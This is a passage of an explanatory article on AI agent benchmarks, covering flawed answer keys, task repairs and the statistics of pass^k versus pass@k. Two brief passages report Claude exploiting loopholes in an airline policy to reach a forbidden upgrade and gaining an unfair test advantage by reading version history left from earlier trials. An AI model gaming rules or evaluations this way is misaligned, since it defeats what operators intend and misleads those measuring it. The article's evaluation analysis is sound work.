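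The policy as written doesn't make clear whether the upgrade is allowed. Anthropic found that Claude stopped using the loopholes when the policy included an explicit statement that it was meant to prevent any path to a modification. The score of 0 therefore seems to result mostly from unclear rules, since the agent could follow the airline's intention once it was written down. A benchmark could fix the task by adding that statement or by accepting the upgrade.

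Anthropic also fixed the loopholes and other faults in the airline tasks and submitted the changes to Sierra. On the original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70.1 percent and the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70 percent. (A footnote in the system card gives 67.9 percent for Opus.) On the corrected tasks, Opus scored 87.8 percent and Sonnet scored 77.4 percent. A company that repairs a benchmark after studying its own model's failures is likely to find the faults that lowered that model's scores, so independent review of such changes is important. Anthropic advises against using the original airline tasks to compare models or to measure how well they follow a policy.

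### The price of one right answer

Designers can try to keep disputed cases out of the benchmark, as Li and colleagues did with ThinkingBox. Li and colleagues also read records of trial runs to find ambiguities that their reviewers had missed. They revised a task only when a run exposed a defect in the task or its evaluator, not just because a model had failed it.

Fixing one correct final state for each task in advance keeps the grading objective, in the sense that a program can apply the same standard to every model. Nobody has to decide afterwards whether an unusual solution was clever or improper, a judgment that could easily favour a well-known model or the benchmark designer's own.

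The drawback is that the benchmark leaves out decisions that require discretion, such as whether to make an exception for a bereaved traveller. Companies may be most nervous about giving these decisions to an agent. The ThinkingBox tasks are based on patterns from real support cases, but Li and colleagues don't claim that they represent the distribution of work in companies. The benchmark's simulated customers are always cooperative and never change their minds.

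A single right answer also requires detailed rules. ThinkingBox's policies range from 945 words for retail to 3,684 for hotel bookings. This level of detail may be realistic, since a company that wants predictable refunds has good reason to write precise rules, and Anthropic advised businesses to do so after the airline case. Leaving out tasks without a single right answer therefore probably matters little for routine refunds and address changes, but much more for complaints and negotiations.

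It also removes only the alternatives that reviewers notice. The airline task seemed to have one correct outcome until a model combined two rules that the task's writers had considered separately.

### Repairing the tasks

The quickest audit starts with the tasks that no model solves. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that version 2.1 of the benchmark, which tests agents on command-line work, changed 28 tasks, many after reports from users. After the changes, every task had at least one successful run, including several that no agent had solved before. Some of the original failures came from mismatched computing resources or changes in outside software, so not all of these tasks had faulty checks.

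Such an audit is good at finding wrong answer keys, because a policy-abiding agent fails those tasks every time. It would miss the credit-card task, which an agent passes 45 percent of the time. It would also miss the exchange of an item for itself if some model made that exchange. Because the audit covers only failures, it finds false fails but not false passes, so its repairs tend to raise scores even when the benchmark has both kinds of fault. Reading every task, as Cuadron and colleagues did, takes longer but avoids this bias.

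For ambiguous tasks, the designer can either clarify the instructions or accept several final states. Cuadron and colleagues did the latter for some tasks by listing several permitted sequences of actions. Written in terms of final states, the rule is

r_action = 1 if s ∈ {s₁, s₂, …, s_m}, and 0 otherwise,

where s is the agent's final database and s₁ to s_m are the accepted ones. One of their airline tasks accepts four totals for the number of bags, and another accepts two different pairs of flights as the second-cheapest option. The check remains strict about everything else, so it still catches side effects.

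The list can grow quickly, though. A task that allows two cards, three baggage totals and two sets of flights has 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 acceptable final states. If the customer has no reason to prefer either card, it is simpler to name one in the instructions. A list also can't include an outcome that its author didn't think of, so checking against a list would still have failed Claude's upgrade.

Assertions can allow for harmless variation with less work. A single assertion could require that the payment came from any of the customer's cards. But it would also pass an agent that charged a different card from the one the customer named, so whoever writes the assertion still has to know which details matter in each task.

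Assertions can't settle a disagreement about the rules either. Claude's solution fails an assertion that requires the basic economy flights to stay the same, but passes one that accepts any change after a paid upgrade. Someone has to decide what the airline wants before writing the assertion. An assertion that requires a $150 certificate is likewise as wrong as an answer key that includes one.

Benchmarks therefore need maintenance as long as people use them, because new models reach outcomes that earlier ones didn't. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench fixed another 19 tasks and removed 8, two of them for unresolved quality or compatibility problems, and its maintainers now treat it as a continuous benchmark. Each repair changes what a score means, so a score is of little use without the version number. For example, a result of 70 percent on the airline tasks could be close to the maximum on the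 original version and mediocre on a corrected one.

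## How is pass^k defined and estimated?

Suppose an agent completes one task in 90 percent of its trials and another in 50 percent. These are the tasks' success probabilities. The symbol θ stands for the chance that a given agent succeeds on a given task in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance that all k of them succeed is θ^k, and the chance that all k fail is (1 − θ)^k. Pass^k and pass@k are averages over the benchmark's tasks:

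pass^k = average over tasks of θ^k

pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − (1 − θ)^k

With four trials, the chance that all four succeed is 0.66 on the first task and 0.06 on the second, so pass^4 is their average, 0.36. Pass@4 is 0.97, because the agent will almost certainly succeed at least once on either task. Pass^1 and pass@1 are both 0.70. The fraction of trials that succeed, which people sometimes mistake for pass^k, also averages 0.70 for any k.

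Averaging the two success probabilities before raising to the fourth power gives 0.24 instead of 0.36. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that this shortcut generally does not give pass^k. The size of the error depends on how much θ varies across tasks.

θ is defined for a fixed agent and a fixed grader, so if the answer key is wrong, θ can be close to 0 however good the agent is. Setting the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero does not make θ exactly 0 or 1. Rounding differences and the way servers group requests can still change a word, and the agent may then take a different route. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several coding agents ten times each on the 500 software repair tasks in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. One agent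 at temperature zero solved 19.8 percent of the tasks in its worst run and 25.2 percent in its best.

### Counting groups of trials

Nobody knows θ, so a benchmark has to estimate pass^k from a limited number of trials. Suppose an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times. Yao and colleagues use these estimates for the task:

pass^k: C(c,k) / C(n,k)

pass@k: 1 − C(n−c,k) / C(n,k)

Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The benchmark's score is the average of the estimates for all its tasks.

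The first formula counts the possible groups of k trials among the n. There are C(n,k) such groups, and C(c,k) of them contain only successes, so the ratio is the share of all-success groups. Each group consists of k independent trials, so the chance that all of them succeed is θ^k. The expected value of the share is therefore also θ^k, which makes the estimate unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many repetitions of the experiment. The same argument works for pass@k with groups that contain only failures. Subtracting their share from 1 gives the share of groups with at least one success.

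For a task with n = 8 trials and c = 6 successes, there are 28 ways to choose two trials and 15 ways to choose two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 15/28, or about 0.54. For groups of four, the counts are 70 and 15, so the estimate of pass^4 is 15/70, or about 0.21. The estimate of pass@4 is 1, because there are only two failures and any group of four must include a success. The agent could still fail four new attempts in a row. If θ were 0.75, this would happen about once in 256 sets of four attempts.

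An obvious alternative is to estimate θ by c/n and put the result into the definition. This is the plug-in estimate. For pass^4 it gives (6/8)^4, or 0.32, which is half as large again as the unbiased estimate. The two methods compare as follows for the same eight trials:

| k | pass^k, unbiased | pass^k, plug-in | pass@k, unbiased | pass@k, plug-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
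| 2 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.996 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.9998 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.99998 |

In both methods, n and c must count complete attempts, not the unit tests within one attempt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) illustrates this error with two agents. One agent's program passes 4 of 10 tests and the other's passes 2 of 5, so each passes 40 percent. Treating the tests as trials gives the first agent a pass@5 of 0.976 and the second a pass@5 of 1. Both figures are meaningless because each agent made only one attempt and its program failed.

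### Why the plug-in estimate is too high

Two trials of a task on which θ is 0.5 illustrate the bias. The true pass^2 is 0.25. The agent succeeds twice with probability 1/4, once with probability 1/2 and never with probability 1/4. The plug-in estimates for these results are 1, 0.25 and 0, and their probability-weighted average is 0.375. The unbiased estimates are 1, 0 and 0, and their weighted average is 0.25.

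Milletarì and Kundu attribute the difference to repeated trials. The unbiased estimate uses groups of different trials, whereas the plug-in estimate is equivalent to drawing k times and putting the trial back after each draw, so the same trial can appear more than once in a group. A repeated trial has the same result each time, so groups with repeats consist entirely of successes more often than groups of separate attempts would, and the plug-in method overestimates pass^k. *Statistics for AI/ML, Part 4* (2025) explains that the method underestimates pass@k because drawing the same failure again uses up a draw that could have found a success.

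The bias shrinks as n grows and k stays the same, but it can be large when k is close to n. For example, an agent with θ = 0.9 has a 12 percent chance of passing 20 trials in a row, but the plug-in estimate of pass^20 from exactly 20 trials averages 26 percent.

The unbiased estimate is 0 whenever c is below k, because no group of k successes exists. When k equals n, the estimate for each task is either 1 or 0, so the benchmark's score is the share of tasks that the agent passed every time.

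Li and colleagues chose the plug-in estimate for ThinkingBox for this reason. They ran 20 trials per task and reported pass^20, and they argue that the unbiased estimate does little to distinguish models on difficult tasks with few successes. But at k = 20, the plug-in estimate does little to distinguish them on those tasks either. A task with 10 successes in 20 trials adds about one millionth of a point to the total, while one with 18 adds 0.12 and one with 19 adds 0.36. The plug-in estimate therefore adds detail almost entirely on tasks that the agent nearly always passes.

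A zero can also be close to correct, because the true chance of 20 successes in a row on a difficult task is itself close to 0. On tasks where the unbiased estimate jumps between 0 and 1, the random errors partly cancel when a benchmark averages over hundreds of tasks. Averaging doesn't remove the plug-in bias, because it is upward on every task where the agent sometimes fails. Reporting a smaller k is a better way to get more resolution from 20 trials. For k = 5, a task with 10 successes has an unbiased estimate of 0.016, and the estimate rises gradually to 1 as the number of successes increases to 20.

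### Two methods in one table

The choice of estimate affects the published ThinkingBox results. Li and colleagues label all their pass^20 figures as plug-in estimates, but they also list how many of the 507 tasks each model passed on all 20 trials. Dividing that number by 507 gives the unbiased estimate:

| Model | Published pass^20 | Tasks passed 20 out of 20 | Unbiased pass^20 |
|---|---|---|---|
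| Claude Opus 5 | 47.53% | 241 | 47.53% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 46.89% | 231 | 45.56% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.62% | 128 | 25.25% |
| Kimi-K3 | 17.60% | 68 | 13.41% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.53% | 70 | 13.81% |
| Grok-4.3 | 0.72% | 0 | 0% |

For every model with a published figure above zero except Claude Opus 5, that figure differs from the share of tasks that the model always passed, as a plug-in estimate should. GPT-5.4's figure is more than five points above its share, while Claude Opus 5's two values are identical.

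Claude Opus 5's published figure almost certainly comes from the unbiased method. A plug-in estimate would match it only if the 160 tasks the model sometimes passed had added almost nothing. The model's overall success rate implies that it passed these tasks 12 times out of 20 on average. With the plug-in method, even one task with 15 successes would have raised the figure to 47.54 percent. All 160 tasks would therefore need to have fewer than 15 successes while still averaging 12, which is very unlikely.

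The published column therefore understates Claude Opus 5's lead over GPT-5.4, which is 16.9 points in the published figures and 22.3 points when both use the unbiased estimate. The choice of estimator also changes the order of some models. Kimi-K3 is about two points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 by the plug-in estimate, but Claude Opus 4.6 passed two more tasks on all 20 trials. A difference of two tasks is too small to matter, but the reversal shows why reports of pass^k should name the estimator as well as k and n.

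### The error on one task

An unbiased estimate can still be far from the truth in any one experiment. The 70 groups of four trials in the earlier example overlap heavily, so they provide much less evidence than 70 separate experiments would. Milletarì and Kundu derive the exact variance of the estimate from this overlap:

Var = Σ w_r × (θ^(2k−r) − θ^(2k)), summed over r from 1 to k

where w_r = C(k,r) × C(n−k, k−r) / C(n,k) is the chance that two randomly chosen groups share exactly r trials. For n = 8, k = 4 and a θ of 0.75, the standard error (the square root of the variance) is 0.29. The true value is only 0.32. Eight trials therefore reveal very little about pass^4 on a single task, and the benchmark's score is useful only because it averages many tasks.

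In practice, researchers have to substitute c/n for θ in this formula. This gives a misleading estimated error of zero when a task has no successes or no failures. An agent with a θ of 0.95 will pass all 20 trials more than a third of the time, so a perfect record doesn't show that it never fails.

*Don't Pass@k* proposes a Bayesian method for small numbers of trials. It starts with a prior, an assumption about how likely each value of θ is before any trials, and updates it with the results. This gives a range of plausible values for θ, even if every trial succeeds. When k is large, the estimate of θ^k depends heavily on the prior. With a prior that treats every θ as equally likely, 20 successes in 20 trials give an expected θ^20 of 0.51. The Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on values near 0 and 1, gives 0.71 for the same results. Li and colleagues also use the Jeffreys prior, but to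 sort tasks by difficulty before training.

### The error on the whole benchmark

A benchmark's average can be wrong because each task has only a few trials, and because another set of tasks might have been easier or harder. Milletarì and Kundu separate these two causes. For M tasks drawn at random from a larger population, with n trials each, the variance of the average success rate is

Var = (v + q/n) / M

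where v is the variance of θ between tasks and q is the average of θ(1 − θ), the random variation within a task. Running more trials reduces only q/n, whereas adding tasks reduces both terms.

Suppose a benchmark has 50 tasks, like the airline part of τ-bench, and θ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. With one trial per task, the standard error is 7.1 percentage points. Eight trials reduce it to 4.6 points, but even an unlimited number would leave it at 4.1, because the benchmark would still have only 50 tasks.

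With 50 randomly drawn tasks, the standard error is at most about 7 points, whatever the distribution of θ. If m is the average success rate, v + q equals m(1 − m), which is never more than 1/4. The variance of the score is therefore at most 1/(4 × 50), and its square root is 0.071. The same limit applies to pass^k, because each task's estimate lies between 0 and 1 and so has a variance of at most 1/4. A 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, so it could reach 14 points on either side of the score. The standard error is at most 4.7 points for the 115 retail tasks and 2.2 points for the 507 tasks in ThinkingBox.

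In the ThinkingBox results, the two causes of error differ between models. GPT-6 Astra either always passed or always failed 378 of the 507 tasks, so nearly all of its variation is between tasks. Its average success rate has a standard error of 2.03 points, which more trials per task would hardly reduce. GPT-5.4 had the same result every time on only 173 tasks, and its standard error is 1.63 points.

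Treating every trial as a separate task makes the standard error much too small. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 trials each and got an average success rate of 48 percent. The correct standard error was 7.3 points, but pooling the 400 results as independent evidence gave 2.5 points. More trials on the same 20 tasks would have reduced the pooled figure further.

A common way to avoid this mistake is to resample whole tasks. From the 507 tasks, Li and colleagues drew 507 at random with replacement, so some appeared several times and others not at all. They kept all 20 results for each task drawn and recalculated the score. Repeating this many times shows how much the score varies with the choice of tasks, and the middle 95 percent of the scores form the confidence interval. For Claude Opus 5's pass^20, the interval is 43.2 to 51.8 percent. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for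 comparing models, uses the same procedure when it has several answers to each question.

All these calculations for a wider population assume that the tasks are a random sample from it. That is doubtful for τ-bench and ThinkingBox, and a narrow confidence interval does not show how an agent would handle the kinds of requests that a benchmark leaves out.

If we only want to know how the agent would perform on the same tasks in another run, only the variation within tasks matters, and more trials can make the error as small as needed. In the earlier example with 50 tasks and eight trials each, this error would be about 2 points instead of 4.6. Bjarnason and colleagues measured the same kind of variation directly by running agents ten times on all 500 tasks. The success rates of the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent and its settings. An improvement of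 two or three points based on one run each could therefore be luck.

Comparing two agents on the same tasks removes some of the error, because a difficult task tends to lower both scores. The right procedure is to average the per-task differences. Milletarì and Kundu compared two versions of a model on ThinkingBox's 104 hotel-booking tasks. Each version's own success rate had a standard error of more than 3 points, but the gap between them was 9.3 points with a standard error of 1.1.

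### When trials are not independent

The formula θ^k requires that trials are independent and that θ is the same in every trial. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) states a weaker condition for using the estimators: the trials must be exchangeable, meaning that their order does not affect the probabilities. Exchangeable trials can still share an influence, such as a slow server. In that case, C(c,k)/C(n,k) correctly estimates the chance that k trials run under the same conditions all succeed, but this chance is no longer θ^k.

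Suppose an agent relies on a booking service that is down one day in ten. The agent succeeds in 80 percent of trials when the service is up and in none when it is down, so its overall success rate is 72 percent. If four trials each take place on a different, randomly chosen day, the chance that all four succeed (pass^4) is 0.72^4, or 27 percent. If all four take place on the same randomly chosen day, it is 0.9 × 0.8^4, or 37 percent. Pass@4, the chance of at least one success, falls from 99 to 90 percent, because every trial fails if the service is down that day. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that shared conditions never lower pass^k for a given overall success rate.

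A benchmark that runs all its trials on one day would instead measure a success rate of either 80 percent or zero, depending on whether the service was working that day. The number of trials would make either result look precise, but readers couldn't tell from either one how often the service fails.

Anthropic lists leftover files, cached data and limited memory among the causes of correlated results. In some internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history from earlier trials. This breaks the assumption differently, because later trials have a higher θ than earlier ones. The complete reset described earlier prevents this.

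Some causes lie outside the environment. *AgentAssay* (2026), which presents a method for testing agents, mentions that a model's provider may store answers to identical requests, limit the rate of requests, or update the model during an experiment. Stored answers make an agent look more consistent than it is. The paper recommends running trials in random order with irregular gaps and finishing before the next likely update. It also recommends varying the temperature between trials, but this is doubtful for estimating pass^k because changing the temperature may change the agent's θ.

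Researchers can test for some of these effects by checking whether failures cluster in time. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) did this for 19 combinations of agent and experimental condition. In the worst case, dependence between successive runs increased the variance by only 15 percent, so the confidence intervals should have been about 7 percent wider. However, the test would miss a condition that affected every run equally, such as a memory limit that was always too low.

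Technical failures matter most when k is large. Li and colleagues retry requests after some temporary server errors, but a trial that still ends in a system error counts as a failure. If 1 percent of trials fail this way, independently of one another, an agent that never makes a mistake will have a pass^20 of only 82 percent. Rerunning those trials would give a fairer picture of the model if the agent didn't cause the errors. A company whose customers will experience the same outages may prefer to count them.

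## How does pass^k relate to success on a single attempt?

An agent's success rate on a single attempt sets limits on its pass^k, but the limits are often far apart. Let m stand for pass^1, the average of θ over the benchmark's tasks. For any k,

m^k ≤ pass^k ≤ m.

If m is 0.7, for example, pass^4 can be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.70, depending on how the agent's successes are spread over the tasks.

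The upper limit holds because θ lies between 0 and 1, so θ^k is never larger than θ. Averaging over the tasks gives pass^k ≤ m. The lower limit follows from the convexity of θ^k. The graph of θ^k curves upward, so it never drops below any of its tangent lines. The tangent at θ = m gives

θ^k ≥ m^k + k × m^(k−1) × (θ − m).

Averaging both sides over the tasks turns the left side into pass^k. The last term vanishes because the average of θ is m, which leaves pass^k ≥ m^k.

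For k of 2 or more, pass^k equals m^k only if θ is the same on every task. It equals m only if, on each task, the agent either always succeeds or always fails, because 0 and 1 are the only probabilities that stay the same when raised to the power k. The value of pass@k lies between m and 1 − (1 − m)^k. For a given m, an agent with the same θ on every task has the highest possible pass@k and the lowest possible pass^k, and the reverse is true of an agent that always succeeds or always fails on each task.

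### Two agents that change places

Suppose agent A has a θ of 0.7 on every task, while agent B always solves the same 60 percent of tasks and never solves the rest.

| | pass^1 | pass@4 | pass^2 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Agent B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A does better than B on a single attempt, and much better when only one of four attempts has to succeed, but B does better when two or more attempts in a row have to succeed.

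Which agent a company should prefer depends on whether it can tell in advance which requests B can handle. If so, it can give those requests to B and the rest to its staff. It couldn't do this with A, which fails three times in ten on every request. If the company can't sort the requests, A will serve more customers.

*SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, treats a pass@1 close to pass^3 as a sign of high consistency. This is correct, since pass@1 is the upper limit of pass^3, but an agent can also be consistent by failing. An agent that always solved the same 6 percent of tasks and never solved the rest would also have equal pass@1 and pass^3.

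### Raising the average to the power k

Raising an agent's overall success rate to the power k, the shortcut mentioned earlier, also gives the lower limit. Anthropic's guide illustrates pass^k with this calculation, in which a 75 percent success rate becomes 42 percent over three trials. The calculation is right for one task, or for a benchmark on which every task has the same θ, but otherwise the result is too low. The guide also describes pass@k as approaching 100 percent by k = 10 while pass^k falls to 0. For agent B, both would stay at 60 percent.

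In the first τ-bench results, GPT-4o succeeded on 61.2 percent of single attempts at the shop tasks. Raising that rate to the eighth power gives an estimated pass^8 of about 2 percent, but the measured pass^8 was just under 25 percent. Working backward gives a similarly misleading estimate. The eighth root of 0.25 is 0.84, so someone who knew only the pass^8 would have guessed a single-attempt success rate of 84 percent instead of 61.2 percent.

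Newer experiments show the same pattern. *LOGIGEN* (2026), which presents a method for generating training tasks, reports that its 32-billion-parameter model had a pass^1 of 81.6 percent and a pass^4 of 56.1 percent on τ²-bench's retail tasks. The shortcut of raising pass^1 to the fourth power would give 44 percent.

Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional assignments. The model passed 19.3 percent of the runs. The shortcut of raising that rate to the fifth power would give a pass^5 of about 0.03 percent, but the model passed 12 of the 87 tasks, or 13.8 percent, all five times. It passed another 12 tasks at least once, and the totals imply that it succeeded on these in about two runs out of five. It never passed the remaining 63. The result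 was therefore the same every time on 75 of the 87 tasks, which is why pass^5 was much closer to its upper limit than to its lower one.

The shortcut fails because it doesn't account for what earlier attempts show about the task. If an agent succeeds at a randomly chosen task, the task is probably one of the easier ones for that agent, so a second attempt is more likely than average to succeed. After k successes in a row, the chance that the next attempt also succeeds is pass^(k+1) / pass^k.

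The leaderboard in Sierra's τ-bench repository lists the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a pass^1 of 0.460, a pass^2 of 0.326, a pass^3 of 0.263 and a pass^4 of 0.225 on the airline tasks. The model's first attempt at a random task therefore had a 46 percent chance of success. The chance that the next attempt at the same task would succeed was 71 percent after one success, 81 percent after two and 86 percent after three. The shortcut of raising pass^1 to the fourth power would have kept the chance at 46 percent throughout and given a pass^4 of 0.045.

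### What a second attempt adds

Pass^2 is the average of θ², and the variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. So

pass^2 − (pass^1)² = variance of θ across tasks.

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the airline tasks, the variance of θ is 0.326 − 0.212 = 0.114. The standard deviation is therefore about 0.34, which is large for a quantity that ranges from 0 to 1.

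Here, pass^1 exceeds pass^2 by 0.134. This difference is the average of θ(1 − θ), the random variation within a task. Two attempts at the same task differ in outcome with probability 2θ(1 − θ), so about 27 percent of such pairs would have different results.

These are the v and q in the earlier formula for the error of a benchmark score, so readers can estimate a rough margin of error from a published pass^1 and pass^2. If the 50 tasks are treated as a sample from a larger population, a v of 0.114 means that the standard error of Claude's 46 percent is at least 4.8 points, however many trials Sierra ran.

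The total variance of a single result is v + q. In the airline example, differences between tasks account for 46 percent of it. Sediqin and colleagues found the same ratio to be 78 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Agents' Last Exam, but their scores include partial credit, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

Pass@2 contains no further information. The chance of at least one success in two attempts is 1 − (1 − θ)², which equals 2θ − θ². Averaging over tasks and rearranging gives

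pass@2 + pass^2 = 2 × pass^1.

Claude's pass@2 was therefore 0.594. The same method works for more attempts. For example, pass@4 equals 4 × pass^1 − 6 × pass^2 + 4 × pass^3 − pass^4, which is about 0.71 for Claude. Readers can calculate pass@4 this way for any benchmark that publishes pass^k for every k up to 4.

The identity also means that if two agents have the same pass^1, the one with the higher pass^2 has a lower pass@2, by the same amount. Its failures are concentrated on particular tasks, so customers who bring those tasks gain little by asking again.

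### Predicting pass^4 from two scores

If θ follows a simple distribution, pass^1 and pass^2 may be enough to predict the rest of the series. The beta distribution is a natural choice, since it covers values from 0 to 1 and has two adjustable parameters, a and b. Writing s for a + b, the average of θ^k under this distribution is

a/s × (a+1)/(s+1) × … × (a+k−1)/(s+k−1).

Sierra's repository gives only the scores, and the following fit to Claude's airline results is an original calculation from them.

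1. The average of θ is a/s. Setting it equal to pass^1 gives a = 0.460s.
2. The second factor, (a+1)/(s+1), must equal pass^2 / pass^1, which is 0.326/0.460, or 0.7087.
3. Substituting the first result into the second gives 0.460s + 1 = 0.7087 × (s + 1). The solution is s = 1.171, so a = 0.539 and b = 0.633.
4. The predicted pass^3 is 0.326 × (a+2)/(s+2) = 0.326 × 0.8006 = 0.261.
5. The predicted pass^4 is 0.261 × (a+3)/(s+3) = 0.261 × 0.8484 = 0.221.

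The reported scores are 0.263 and 0.225. Both parameters are below 1, so the distribution is U-shaped, with most tasks near 0 or 1.

The same calculation for other rows of the leaderboard gives mixed results:

| Model and domain | Predicted pass^3 | Reported pass^3 | Predicted pass^4 | Reported pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October), airline | 0.261 | 0.263 | 0.221 | 0.225 |
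| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October), retail | 0.510 | 0.509 | 0.465 | 0.462 |
| GPT-4o, airline | 0.205 | 0.220 | 0.165 | 0.200 |
| GPT-4o, retail | 0.431 | 0.430 | 0.392 | 0.383 |

The fit is worst for GPT-4o on the airline tasks, likely because GPT-4o almost always passed a small group of them, and a smooth curve can't represent such a group well.

Even the close matches are weaker evidence for the beta distribution than they look. With a pass^1 of 0.460 and a pass^2 of 0.326, pass^3 must lie between 0.231 and 0.293 for any distribution, so a prediction near the middle can't be far wrong. The possible range widens as k grows. An agent that never solves 35 percent of the tasks and has a θ of 0.71 on the others would match Claude's pass^1 and pass^2. So would an agent that always solves 28 percent and has a θ of 0.25 on the rest. But the first would have a pass^8 of 4 percent, and the second would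 have one of 28 percent. The beta fit gives 15 percent, and pass^1 and pass^2 alone aren't enough to tell whether that is right.

GPT-4o's results on the shop tasks provide a partial test of the fit in the table. Extending the fit to k = 8 gives a pass^8 of 31 percent. Yao and colleagues reported a run with nearly the same pass^1, but its pass^8 was just under 25 percent. Fitting a curve is therefore a reasonable way to estimate a missing pass^3 but a poor substitute for running eight trials.

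### The same request eight times, or eight different requests

Pass^8 is the chance that an agent succeeds all eight times when it attempts one randomly chosen task eight times. If eight customers instead each bring a task drawn independently from a large pool, and each has a chance m of being served successfully, then the shortcut m^8 correctly gives the chance that all eight are. For GPT-4o in 2024, the chance of successfully serving eight customers with unrelated requests at the shop was about 2 percent, compared with just under 25 percent for eight customers with the same request.

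Sierra explains pass^8 using eight cases of the same issue with different customers, which correctly keeps the issue fixed. *AgentWorld* (2026), a framework that tests agents on simulated users, drops this condition. In its example, an agent succeeds in 8 out of 10 trials and has a pass^8 of 2.2 percent, which the paper interprets as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. This is correct only if all eight users make the same request. Even then, 2.2 percent is a very uncertain estimate because it comes from only ten trials. If the agent's true success rate θ were 0.8, the chance would be 17 percent.

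The benchmark's pass^k applies to repetitions of one task, so it can also be misleading for long jobs, whose steps usually differ. In *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, Brooker (2026), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, observes that people often use agents for several steps and are happy only if every step works. He considers pass^k a much better metric for this than pass@k. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have completed a job made up of four random airline tasks only 4.5 percent of the time, while its pass^4 was 22.5 percent.

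Over a large number of different customers, the expected share of failures depends only on pass^1. Agent A will fail about 300 customers in a thousand and agent B about 400. The difference in their pass^k affects which customers they fail. If an airline cancels a flight and eight passengers ask for the same rebooking, B has a 60 percent chance of serving all of them and a 40 percent chance of serving none. A will probably serve five or six. B's failures happen every time, so the company can find and fix them more easily, but until it does, B will fail a passenger who calls back with the same request.

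### Which measure to report

Pass^1 is the right measure for a service that handles many different requests and has one chance at each. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, recommends it for any claim about deployment. The guide reserves pass@k for claims about capability and warns against switching between the two without saying so to make a result look better. It also calls pass@1 a measure of reliability, whereas Yao and colleagues use that word for pass^k. Readers therefore need to know which measure was used to interpret a claim that a model has become "more reliable".

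Pass@k suits work such as programming, where tests can identify a successful attempt. Brooker accepts it for simple tasks with reliable evaluators and no human waiting for the answer. Elsewhere he calls it "exponentially forgiving", because a large enough k makes almost anything look good. His example is rolling a twenty-sided die where only one face counts as a success. Pass@1 is 5 percent, and pass@100 is 99.4 percent.

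Pass^k is most useful for recurring jobs and for deciding which tasks an agent can do without supervision. The value of k should depend on how many times the agent will do the job. An agent that prepares the same report every working day makes about 20 attempts a month. For a 90 percent chance of a month without a mistake, it needs a θ of about 0.995, or one failure in about 190 attempts. A benchmark with four or eight trials per task can't show whether an agent is that reliable.

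Milletarì and Kundu recommend reporting all three measures with their uncertainties, since none can replace the others. Bjarnason and colleagues also compute pass@k and pass^k alongside the average, and they criticize many papers for reporting only pass@1, often from a single run. Reporting all three numbers takes little space, and readers can easily check that they are consistent by using the identities above.

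One can also report the share of tasks on which θ exceeds some threshold τ. *Beyond Pass@k: Breadth-Depth Metrics for Reasoning Boundaries* (2025) calls this share Cover@τ and proves that pass@k is a weighted average of it over all thresholds. Pass^1 gives every threshold the same weight. As k grows, pass@k puts more of its weight on low thresholds, until it measures only the share of tasks that the agent has any chance of solving.

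The same reasoning applies to pass^k, except that high thresholds get more weight. A threshold t gets the weight k × t^(k−1), so half the weight falls on thresholds above 0.84 in pass^4 and above 0.92 in pass^8. Some readers may find the threshold version easier to use. "The agent solves 40 percent of the tasks at least nine times in ten" is a clearer guide for a manager than a pass^8 of 40 percent, though estimating it also takes many trials per task.

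### Hard tasks and harmless variation

One objection to pass^k is that it penalises agents for harmless variation on hard tasks. Suppose agent B improves and now succeeds on half of its attempts at the 40 percent of tasks it used to fail. Its pass^1 rises from 0.60 to 0.80 and its pass@4 from 0.60 to 0.975, but its pass^4 only rises from 0.60 to 0.625. Someone who looked only at pass^4 would miss most of the progress.

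Still, pass^4 did not fall. Raising θ on any task can never lower pass^k, so an agent doesn't lose points by sometimes succeeding where it used to fail, but it gains very few until it succeeds nearly every time. This is reasonable for a recurring job with no supervision, where a success rate of one half is of little use.

The objection is much stronger against measures of consistency that leave out how often the agent succeeds. The gap between B's pass^1 and pass^4 grew from nothing to 17.5 points, so judging B by that gap would suggest that the improvement had made it worse. Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* scores the reproducibility of outcomes separately from accuracy. One agent with an accuracy of 32.1 percent has an outcome consistency of 0.69, while another with 72.3 percent has only 0.58. The first is more predictable, but most airlines would choose the second.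 Princeton lists accuracy in the same table, which makes the scores hard to misread there, but a consistency score quoted without accuracy could easily mislead.

Whether variation is harmless also depends on what the agent does when it fails. Suppose two agents each solve a difficult request half of the time. If the first hands the request to a colleague when it fails, its inconsistency takes up some staff time, but if the second sends the refund to the wrong account, its inconsistency is serious. A binary reward is 0 for both failures, so both agents have the same pass^k. A benchmark could separate them with a second check on the same trials that accepts either the correct database or an untouched one. The pass^k of this check would be the chance that the agent leaves no wrong records in k attempts. An agent that did nothing would score 100 percent, so the result would need to be read alongside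 the ordinary pass^1.

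## What have repeated trials shown, and how much of the inconsistency comes from the grading?

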